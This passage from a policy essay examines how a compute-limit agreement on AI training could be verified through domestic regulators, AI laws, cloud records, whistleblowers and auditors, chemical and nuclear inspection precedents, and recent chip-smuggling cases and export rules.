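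Filtered monitoring would be harder for C to trust. A and B can each send engineers to take the devices apart, but C may have nobody who could find a flaw in them. The rivalry between A and B offers C some reassurance, because each would gladly expose tampering by the other. But it would not protect C if the two agreed to overlook each other's undeclared sites, or to accuse C of having one. Smaller states could jointly hire specialists from universities and insist that the agreement give these specialists the same access to the devices as A's and B's engineers.

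C also needs a say in what the verifier investigates. Scher and colleagues suggest that their draft's council could later admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. The Netherlands might qualify because of ASML, but most countries would not. C should at least be able to request an inspection without A's or B's approval. C has something to offer in return, since its customs records and the data centre on its territory may be useful to the verifier.

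C might still prefer a verifier that refused all tips, because C could never check them or offer comparable tips of its own. But A and B would keep spying whatever the verifier did, and would act on what they found. If the verifier refused to look at their intelligence, C would have no neutral body to ask whether a claim from A's agencies was true.

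## What changes when a government monitors its own companies?

Suppose the 32,000 undeclared H100s belong to a company in state A, and the verifier is A's regulator. The regulator doesn't need the company's consent to demand purchase orders and electricity bills, send inspectors into the building, or question engineers under oath, and prosecutors can charge anyone who lies. The regulator has little reason to recruit an informant to learn what a subpoena (a legal order to produce documents or testify) would reveal within weeks.

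### What the law can compel

American law illustrates how far these powers can go. The Defense Production Act of 1950 let the president demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, and the federal government based an AI reporting rule on it in 2023. Knowingly giving a federal agency false information on an important point is a crime that carries up to five years in prison. A company can't withhold records on the grounds that they would incriminate it, although its employees may refuse to testify against themselves.

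The US Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that government inspectors usually need a warrant to enter a business that refuses to admit them. But the court added that a judge may issue the warrant without evidence against the particular firm, if the firm was chosen under a neutral inspection plan. Congress could therefore probably authorise random inspections of data centres.

A government can also restrict a company's access to the chips it needs for its next model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. A company that hid one training run would risk losing its chip supply for all later ones, which might deter it more than a fine. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms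 or distributed training removed the need for huge clusters.

A company can challenge a subpoena in court, and the dispute may outlast a 90-day training run. The law should therefore require companies to file the main records before training starts, and should let the regulator pause a suspicious run while a judge considers the case.

### What can a company hide?

A company would struggle to hide a new site. State B can order its utility, customs service and main chipmaker to falsify their records, but a company deals with firms that the regulator can question separately. The 32,000 chips alone would cost nearly $1 billion, and the company would have to deceive its financial auditors, its bank, the chip seller, the utility and the local building department throughout construction.

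Hiding a forbidden run at a declared site is much easier. A developer with as many chips as OpenAI is estimated to have had at the end of 2025 could do the run with less than 2% of them over three months. It would buy no extra chips, and its electricity bill would barely change. It would only have to record the run as serving customers or as a series of unrelated experiments. The regulator's instruments would work no better at a domestic site than in B's data centres, but the regulator could read the company's internal messages and compare different engineers' accounts.

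A company could plausibly keep a prohibited training run secret for a few months but probably not for ten years, though this is a guess. Engineers change employers, and a company can't jail them for talking. A state can make disclosure a serious crime, and states have kept weapons programmes secret for much longer.

Companies used to have to release a model to earn money from it, which gave them a reason not to keep it secret. That reason is weaker now that a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that much of the best information about this automated research stays inside the companies, and that disclosure laws cover very little of it.

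### Spying at home

The United States restricts its intelligence agencies more tightly at home than abroad. The National Security Act of 1947 gives the CIA no police or subpoena powers and no role in internal security. Executive Order 12333 of 1981 limits what agencies may collect about "United States persons", which include most companies incorporated in the country. To wiretap a target in the United States for intelligence purposes, the government generally has to convince a special court that the target is probably a foreign power or its agent, and a company that trains too large a model for its own profit is neither. Congress and successive presidents tightened these rules after a Senate investigation in 1975 and 1976 found that agencies had opened Americans' mail and spied on protest movements.

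The FBI is the main exception, because it is both a police force and a domestic intelligence agency. If exceeding the compute limit were a crime, the FBI could ask an ordinary judge for a search warrant. It would have to defend its evidence at trial, so an anonymous tip would not be enough for a conviction.

Using spy satellites domestically is also sensitive. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security planned an office to give domestic authorities more access to spy-satellite images, but it dropped the plan in 2009 after objections over privacy. A compute regulator would lose little without these images, since it can buy commercial ones or visit the building.

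China restricts its intelligence agencies much less than the United States does. Article 7 of its National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and its Ministry of State Security operates at home and abroad. The law also says that agencies must respect citizens' rights, but a Chinese company is unlikely to defeat them in court. Beijing could therefore monitor its own developers more closely than Washington could, though it would not have to share what it found with anyone else.

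American agencies can still help in two ways. They may learn the name of an American buyer by watching a smuggler abroad. They can also advise companies on security, and Belfield expects developers to need that advice to protect their models from foreign states. A developer would presumably tell these advisers less if they reported to the compute regulator, so the government should keep security advice separate from compute regulation.

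### The offices that already hold the data

Civilian offices collect much of what a regulator would want to know, for other reasons.

| Office | What it can see | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tax authority | Deductions for chips and buildings | Returns may arrive after the run, and the law keeps them confidential |
| Customs | Chips and servers entering the country | Who uses them after a resale |
| Energy agencies and utilities | Large grid connections and consumption | What the electricity is for |
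| Securities regulator | Major purchases and leases of listed companies | Private developers disclose much less |
| Export-control office | Chip sellers, brokers and foreign buyers | Chips that never leave the country |

With all these records, a regulator could list every grid connection above 20 megawatts, remove the factories and declared data centres, compare the rest with chip purchases and visit the sites that remained. The signs would be the same as in the search for B's secret site, but the regulator could get the records by asking. Congress would first have to let the offices share them for this purpose.

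Companies might resist their own government's monitoring in court. In January 2024 the US Energy Information Administration began an emergency survey that required cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. A mining company and an industry association sued, and within weeks the agency abandoned the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. The dispute was largely about the agency's use of emergency procedures, so an ordinary survey with time for public comment might have survived.

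### What the current laws require

The United States briefly had something close to a declaration of training runs. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about planned and ongoing runs above 10^26 operations. They also had to report the existence and location of clusters capable of more than 10^20 FLOP/s. At 10^15 FLOP/s per H100, the cluster threshold was 100,000 chips. A company with a cluster of 32,000 H100s therefore didn't have to report the cluster, but it did have to report any run on it above 10^26 operations. Belfield, writing while the order was in force, expected usage reports and data-centre audits to follow. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

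The European Union's AI Act now comes closest. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its preamble counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning towards the total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. A cluster of 32,000 H100s would cross it after about nine days, so the developer would have to notify the Commission by day 23 at the latest, long before the cluster reached 10^26 FLOP on day 90.

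Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, request access to the source code and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also act on models that developers have not notified, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to them. But it must first learn that a model exists, and its powers do not include searching for unknown data centres. The Act also exempts military uses and most research before a model reaches the market, so a company that kept a model for internal use could argue that it had nothing to notify.

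The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it does not require anyone to report a training run. A developer must publish a report on a model by the time the model is deployed. The report must include details such as the model's languages and intended uses, but it need not include the compute. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A false statement about that risk can cost such a developer up to $1 million, about a thousandth of the price of 32,000 H100s. The maximum was $10 million until a late change, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

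From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the law's definitions, with the aim of making them verifiable by outsiders. Financial auditors can already verify the revenue threshold, but nobody outside the company can yet verify the number of FLOP.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* resembles California's, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with that office. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for leaving false information uncorrected is $1,000 a day. The statement does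 not have to mention chips or training runs. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the department may consider additional reporting requirements, so it could perhaps ask about compute without a new law.

Illinois will require similar disclosure statements from 2027 and outside audits from 2028. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state's senate and 110 to 0 in its house.

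| Law | Who declares | Who checks | Does anyone look for undeclared training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers notify models above 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | No regular search, but the Commission can follow up alerts |
| California | Developers publish safety documents and report incidents | Office of Emergency Services reviews incidents; Attorney General enforces | No |
| New York, from 2027 | As in California, plus a statement of identity and ownership | New state office and Attorney General | No |
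| Illinois, from 2027 and 2028 | Much as in New York | Private auditors, emergency agency and Attorney General | No, though an auditor might come across it |

An executive order of June 2026 set up a federal review of new frontier models that is voluntary for developers. Fist and colleagues describe two bills that would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on the risks of models that companies use internally, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models with a demonstrated ability to accelerate AI research. As Fist and colleagues describe them, neither bill would create a register of training runs.

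### Cloud companies as a second source

Many developers rent their chips, so the cloud company has its own record of how many they used and for how long. A three-month run on 32,000 H100s takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, for example, the bill would be nearly $140 million. A regulator could compare such bills with the developer's declared runs without seeing any code.

A customer could avoid attention by renting 8,000 chips from each of four cloud companies. Each company would see only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and only a regulator with reports from all four could calculate the total. American banking law offers a model. It requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 and makes it a crime to split a payment to stay under that amount.

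Belfield suggests that auditors receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. In one version, which he takes from Shavit, a system sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too late may be busy with an unreported training run or with serving customers, so the auditor would still need a record of the chip's lawful work.

American policy on cloud companies has mostly concerned foreigners. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models. The rule would not have covered American customers, and the department had not finalised it when Trump revoked the 2023 order.

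Cloud records don't help if a developer owns its data centres, as Google and Meta do. Even if the developer rents them, the provider may not be neutral, because Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. The law should therefore make the provider liable for its own false or missing reports.

### Employees who speak up

Unlike an informant in state B, an engineer who reports an American company to the American government helps enforce the law, and the government can protect their job.

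California bars AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of its AI law to the Attorney General or a federal authority. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that employees can also sue on their own behalf.

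These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. A late change to the bill removed contractors from coverage. A technician who noticed 32,000 chips working on an unlisted project would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Exceeding 10^26 FLOP isn't illegal in California, so that law might not protect the technician's report. The general law would be much more useful if the limit were legally binding.

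In the EU, the general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois lets covered employees call an existing state hotline, while New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. None of the three American state laws offers whistleblowers a reward. Even if they paid 10 to 30% of the penalty, as the US securities regulator does, a $1 million penalty would yield at most $300,000, which might not persuade an engineer with valuable company shares to report a breach.

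Legal protection could still make small conspiracies much more likely to be exposed. In the earlier example, each of 50 people had an assumed 0.2% chance a year of reporting a secret, which made the chance that any of them would report it less than 10% a year. If protection raised each person's chance to 1%, the combined chance would be about 40%.

### Outside auditors

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois law the first in the country to require outside audits of large AI developers. Each year an auditor will judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The auditor may see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer can forbid copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The audit covers the law's requirements, such as the safety framework, and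 does not require anyone to add up training compute.

The state also depends on what the developer passes on, because the developer sends it a redacted copy of the report. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), even a state official who asks for the report receives a redacted version, though senators amended the bill again before passing it.

Qualified auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins expects that traditional auditors will lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers will lack auditing experience or independence. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the state's bill required audits only from 2030 so that the profession had time to grow. The final law dropped the audit requirement.

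In Illinois the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, suggests that this incentive matters. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. In the test group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. A compute regulator could copy the arrangement and charge developers for it, as New York will charge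 them for the cost of its new office.

Companies have also promised outside scrutiny that the law doesn't require. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Someone who spends months in a laboratory may hear about a large training run that an annual audit would miss. But an evaluator who studies what models can do won't necessarily see the chip records, so the assignment would have to include checking compute. The company could also end the arrangement when the evaluator found a problem.

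The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a similar weakness. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The audits could become useful to a regulator if Congress made them compulsory and required the results to go to the government as well as the board.

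### A regulator that relies on the company

A regulator can have full legal powers and still not know what to ask for. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, had delegated much of the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. FAA staff did not fully understand the plane's new flight-control software, and that software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software. The FAA had not caught the deception in time, although prosecutors could punish it afterwards.

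A compute regulator could end up in the same position. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^25 FLOP for a model and classifies another 3 × 10^25 as unrelated experiments. The regulator needs someone who understands how the developer builds models to decide whether the experiments were part of the model's training, and most such people work for developers. If the regulator relies on them, they may be judging colleagues or future employers.

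The regulator could reduce this dependence by hiring a small permanent team at close to industry salaries, requiring its members to wait before returning to the companies they inspected, and asking engineers from two developers to comment on each other's anonymised records. Measurements that need little expertise also help. For example, a cloud bill or a power meter can show that a developer has left 30 million chip-hours unexplained, although it can't determine what counts as training.

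### A government that wants the run to succeed

All these domestic powers depend on the government wanting to find the violation. It may not want to if its armed forces want the model or it fears that a rival is ahead. It could classify the project, tell the regulator to stay away and prosecute any engineer who discloses it. Existing laws leave some room for this. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

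A government can also help a company violate the agreement without ordering it to, for instance by leaving the regulator short of staff or taking six months to approve a subpoena. In some countries, independent courts, legislators and newspapers can expose this. A foreign government has more difficulty recognising it, because a deliberately slow investigation looks much like an incompetent one.

The Soviet Union went furthest in using a civilian organisation as cover. In the 1970s it created Biopreparat, officially a maker of medicines and vaccines, to develop biological weapons in violation of a treaty it had signed, so it was not going to investigate the organisation. Western agencies had long suspected a weapons programme, but they learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, about fifteen years after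 Biopreparat was founded.

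## Who answers for companies in an agreement between states?

An agreement between states A and B binds the two governments. A's companies have not signed it and owe their duties to A alone, so if one of them trains a forbidden model, B can only complain to A.

After signing a treaty, a state usually passes a national law that turns its commitments into duties for companies, with penalties for violations. A government office then collects the companies' declarations, forwards them to the international verifier, and escorts inspectors into the plants.

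How much A has to answer for depends on the agreement's wording. Under the general rule set out by the UN's International Law Commission in 2001, a state is responsible for what a company does if the company exercises governmental authority or acts on the state's instructions or under its control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. Otherwise the state answers only for its own failures, such as not trying to prevent the violation. A can defend itself by showing that it tried to stop a run above the ceiling if it promised not to "allow" one, but not if it promised that no such run would take place on its territory. The stricter promise gives A more reason to police its companies, but also a reason to cover up any violation it finds. A sensible compromise would excuse A if it reports the run and stops it within a fixed time.

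### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies this chain to thousands of commercial plants. Article VII requires each member state to ban everyone on its territory from doing what the treaty bans states from doing, to enforce that ban with criminal penalties, and to name a national authority that deals with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects the chemical companies' declarations and accompanies the inspectors. BIS also enforces the export controls on AI chips.

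The treaty lists chemicals in three schedules, by how useful they are for weapons and how much lawful industry needs them. A fourth class covers ordinary plants that make organic chemicals in bulk and might be converted to make weapons. The figures below are approximate and describe a typical year before the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Class | Example | Sites open to inspection | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
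| Schedule 1: weapons agents and their closest precursors | Sarin | Under 30 | 11 |
| Schedule 2: precursors with modest industrial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | 200 | 42 |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in large amounts | Phosgene, used in plastics | 400 | 19 |
| Other organic chemical plants | Many | Over 4,000 | 169 |

A Schedule 2 site could therefore expect a visit about every five years and an ordinary plant about every 25. Inspectors give 48 hours' notice at a Schedule 2 site and can stay for four days. At Schedule 3 sites and ordinary plants they give five days' notice and stay for one day, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year. Five days' notice is tolerable at a chemical plant because traces linger in the pipes, but a data centre can switch to other work within seconds. Inspectors there would depend on records that the company cannot rewrite.

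Chemical companies accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because their trade associations had helped to work out the rules, and governments had run trial inspections in real plants before the treaty opened for signature. Inspectors may collect only the information they need. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and a company can shield equipment that has nothing to do with the treaty. AI companies would want at least as much protection, since a model's weights can be copied onto a few disks.

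National laws can limit inspections of companies. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate ratified the treaty on the condition that no samples leave the country for analysis. Similar exceptions in a compute agreement would let either government keep inspectors out of the data centre they most needed to see.

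As far as the public record shows, no routine inspection of a company has exposed a chemical weapons programme. The inspections may have deterred companies, or there may have been little to find. The best-known violation since the treaty took effect was committed by a government, Syria's. The treaty allows challenge inspections in such cases, but no state has requested one.

### A uranium plant run by a company

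Chemical inspectors rarely visit a typical site, but the IAEA watches some commercial plants closely. One is at Gronau in Germany, where a subsidiary of Urenco enriches uranium for power stations. Two German utilities own a third of Urenco, and the British and Dutch governments own the rest.

The chain there includes an extra body, the European Commission, which has its own nuclear inspectors. The plant's operator reports its uranium directly to the Commission, and the IAEA checks the same accounts under an agreement with the Commission and the member states.

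Centrifuge plants posed a problem that data centres share. Inspectors had to confirm that the centrifuges were not making weapons-grade uranium, but their design was a commercial secret that could also help other states build bombs. In the early 1980s, the countries with this technology agreed on a compromise with the IAEA. A few times a year, inspectors can demand to enter the centrifuge halls, and the operator must let them in within two hours. This gives the company time to cover sensitive equipment, but not to rearrange the pipework. The inspectors follow an agreed route and look for changes in the pipework.

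These checks protect against the diversion of uranium but not the theft of knowledge. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them for its bomb. The uranium accounts could not have revealed the theft. A compute verifier could likewise account for every chip at a company while someone stole a model's weights. The Dutch authorities did suspect Khan, and the former prime minister Ruud Lubbers said in 2005 that the CIA had asked them to leave him alone so it could keep watching him. If that is true, an intelligence agency let a violation continue to learn from it.

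### Three kinds of cheating

If B learns of a forbidden training run at a company in A, it has to know how far A's government was involved before deciding what to do.

| Who cheats | Who can force answers | What intelligence must find out |
|---|---|---|
| A company deceives its own government | The company's own government | Whether the government knew |
| A government cheats through companies | Nobody inside the country | Who gave the orders, and which companies belong together |
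| A company trains in a country outside the agreement | The host country, if it wants to | Where the chips are and who is really using them |

When a company deceives its own government, the government's subpoenas will usually uncover more than spying would. But the limits on American agencies' spying at home do not bind Chinese agencies, so Beijing could learn of a secret training run in California before Washington did. Beijing's best response would probably be to tip off the American regulator discreetly. It would also get some evidence of whether Washington had been involved from how quickly the regulator acted.

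If B's government is behind the cheating, the legal chain can mislead the verifier. The national law exists, the declarations arrive on time and officials accompany the inspectors, but the cheating government controls all three. Shavit warns about runs spread across several firms. Eight companies with 4,000 H100s each could complete a forbidden run together in three months, while each stayed far below the ceiling. B's regulator receives all eight reports and would be best placed to notice, but B has told the regulator not to. An international verifier that judged each company separately would see eight lawful runs. It should therefore treat B's chips as one stock and also check whether each company's own records can explain the weights found there. Intelligence can add what the records omit, for instance that the eight companies take instructions from one office or share engineers.

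Inspectors cannot reach a company that trains its models in a country outside the agreement. The company's home state can make the training run a crime wherever it takes place, but would have to draft the law carefully. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to extend their criminal law to what their nationals do abroad, but this requirement covers only people, not companies.

The home state would still have to find the training run. Nuclear smuggling offers a partial precedent. In the early 2000s a Malaysian engineering company made centrifuge parts for Libya's secret nuclear programme, on an order from Khan's smuggling network. The company said it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Inspectors had no reason to visit its workshop, but American and British intelligence had infiltrated the network, and in October 2003 they had a ship carrying the parts diverted to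 Italy.

Members can also press other states to join by restricting trade with them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has barred its members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members since 2000. A similar ban on trading AI chips with non-members would give countries that want data centres a reason to join, at least as long as members make nearly all the good chips.

### How many chips get through

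American export controls on AI chips are the closest existing test of these problems. They differ from an agreement because China never consented to them and, as Epoch AI notes, selling the restricted chips inside China is legal. The smuggling figures therefore probably overstate how much smuggling would occur under an agreement that China was trying to keep, though they may be a fair guide if China was trying to evade it.

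Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025 is the highest of three public estimates. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Its *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate through 2025, for a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

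The three estimates overlap, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, and all three rely on much the same press reports. Part of the underlying evidence is the 132 listings for restricted chips that CNAS (2025) found on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS described the data as patchy and probably unreliable.

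Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways as a check. Its median estimate was 530,000 based on chips known to have left lawful supply chains, and 700,000 based on sellers visible inside China. The first figure depends heavily on a guess that the authorities and journalists had detected about a quarter of the diverted chips. Epoch AI based that guess on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for a range of 10% to 80%.

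### How the cases came to light

The largest prosecution became public in March 2026, when federal agents arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors charged him and two others with diverting billions of dollars' worth of servers to China, but that the indictment did not name the company. According to Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, the Justice Department says that servers worth over half a billion dollars left in about six weeks in spring 2025, and that video shows workers using hair dryers to move labels from real servers to dummies.

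The supposed buyer was a company in Bangkok. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that officials believe Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space its purchases needed, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts in total. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly nation is an opportunity, "not a 'red flag' to be feared". New companies often order equipment before they have a building, but a verifier could have asked where the building was going to be without needing any secret information.

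Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is a less settled case. It has denied smuggling, and the authorities had announced no charges against it by mid-November 2026. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. The Commerce Department requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and the next month its agents visited Megaspeed with the Singaporean police.

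Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them in an audit late that year, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because the only published count comes from the company that sold the chips.

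Other cases began differently. Singapore charged three men with misleading server suppliers after what its government described as an anonymous tip. In August 2025, American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in California. Part of the evidence was that an American export officer in Singapore had looked for a supposed buyer and found no such company at the address. Protos' *YouTube beat Wall Street to the Nvidia scandal* (2026) mentions a $160 million smuggling ring that prosecutors broke up in December 2025. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* reports that Taiwan charged a group that included an Nvidia employee in August 2026. Around the start of October, American agents arrested a man over $300 million worth of servers. Prosecutors have said less about what first led them to these last three cases.

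Journalists and researchers found much on their own. In an August 2025 documentary, the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus followed chips from American resellers to Chinese buyers, more than a year before the government said publicly that it was investigating Megaspeed. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, traced 50 shipments worth a total of $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. That would buy about 450 H100s at the price used earlier. Public records can reveal the routes, but the shipments traced this way are a tiny part of the estimated volume.

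The role of intelligence is hard to judge, since agencies may have supplied leads that never appear in court papers. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* relays a CNN report that intercepts had indicated an affair between a Megaspeed executive and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia. Officials disagreed about evidence that Chinese intelligence had recruited her. Such intercepts may give a verifier reason to distrust a seller's assurances, but they don't show how many servers are in a warehouse.

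### Visits to buyers

American officials can visit a buyer abroad, usually with the host government's consent, to see whether the goods are there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out about 1,500 of these end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, across all controlled products. It had roughly a dozen officers stationed abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

That is very little for counting chips. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would fill 17,000 servers at eight chips each. An officer who read one server's serial number a minute would need 35 working days to read them all, not counting travel between sites.

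Inspectors are also easy to fool when their visits are announced. Gregory Allen, a technology analyst, told a House committee in 2025 about smugglers who copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines before an inspection. Inspectors would be harder to deceive this way if they verified each chip's identity cryptographically, as in the location checks described earlier.

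The government has so few officers that it leaves most of the vetting to the sellers. Nvidia's trade compliance team has about three dozen of the company's 42,000 employees, according to a New York Times examination carried by The Business Times. The article also reports that more than $800 million worth of equipment with Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed in the eight months after Nvidia says it blocked the company.

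The government may also hold back its own investigators. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling* cites unnamed people who say staff had to send all requests to Nvidia through a senior Commerce official in the weeks after Nvidia's general counsel called that official. The bureau says it enforces the rules "strictly by the book". In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), a source claims that cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators turned to the FBI. These accounts are anonymous, and the dispute is still under way. But if they are even partly right, a government that strongly wanted to keep chips out of China struggled to investigate its country's most valuable company. A foreign government relying on the same office to enforce an agreement would have reason to worry.

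### Training in someone else's data centre

Chinese companies could also lawfully use restricted chips by renting them abroad. MeriTalk describes a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell that cites reports of Alibaba and ByteDance training models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The equivalent case under a compute agreement is a company that trains in a third country.

The Commerce Department's answer is its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which adds § 744.24 to the export regulations. Anyone who ships covered chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China.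 The Department will judge applications case by case.

The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents a significant volume to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect, or face restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November 2026, so the deadline is 17 February 2027. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users of online shops and social media.

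The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the Department receives the required reports, which are due monthly according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls, so a state outside an agreement would have something to lose by hosting forbidden training.

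National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the rate assumed earlier, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is strict enough for the ceiling in the example. A Chinese company would have to rent from 43 separate data centres to assemble 32,000 chips without crossing the threshold at any of them. The rule addresses this by adding up "linked" data centres that share work, but each operator sees only its own customer and might not know about the links.

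Sellers and data centres must find out who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. If a data centre refuses to provide this information, that is a warning sign the seller must resolve. Katten notes that the rule also covers customers who train models on behalf of companies from the restricted countries, so those companies could not avoid it by using a front company in Singapore.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Department had previously advised that the export regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it had supported a bill to give it that authority. A foreign operator could challenge the rule on those grounds, though one that needs more Nvidia chips may prefer to obey.

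An agreement could borrow much of this, especially the checks on customers' ownership and the continuing duty after sale. It would also need a way to check how many FLOP went into a model, since the ceiling limits that and the rule covers who is renting the chips. The rule would not help China find an American company that trained abroad, and it gives little control over a data centre full of Chinese chips. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. If host countries required this for everyone's chips, it would be more useful to both sides than the rule.

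### When companies agree among themselves

Leading AI companies could also promise each other not to exceed a ceiling on training compute, without waiting for their governments. This would be faster than negotiating a treaty, but the companies would have far fewer ways than states to check on one another.

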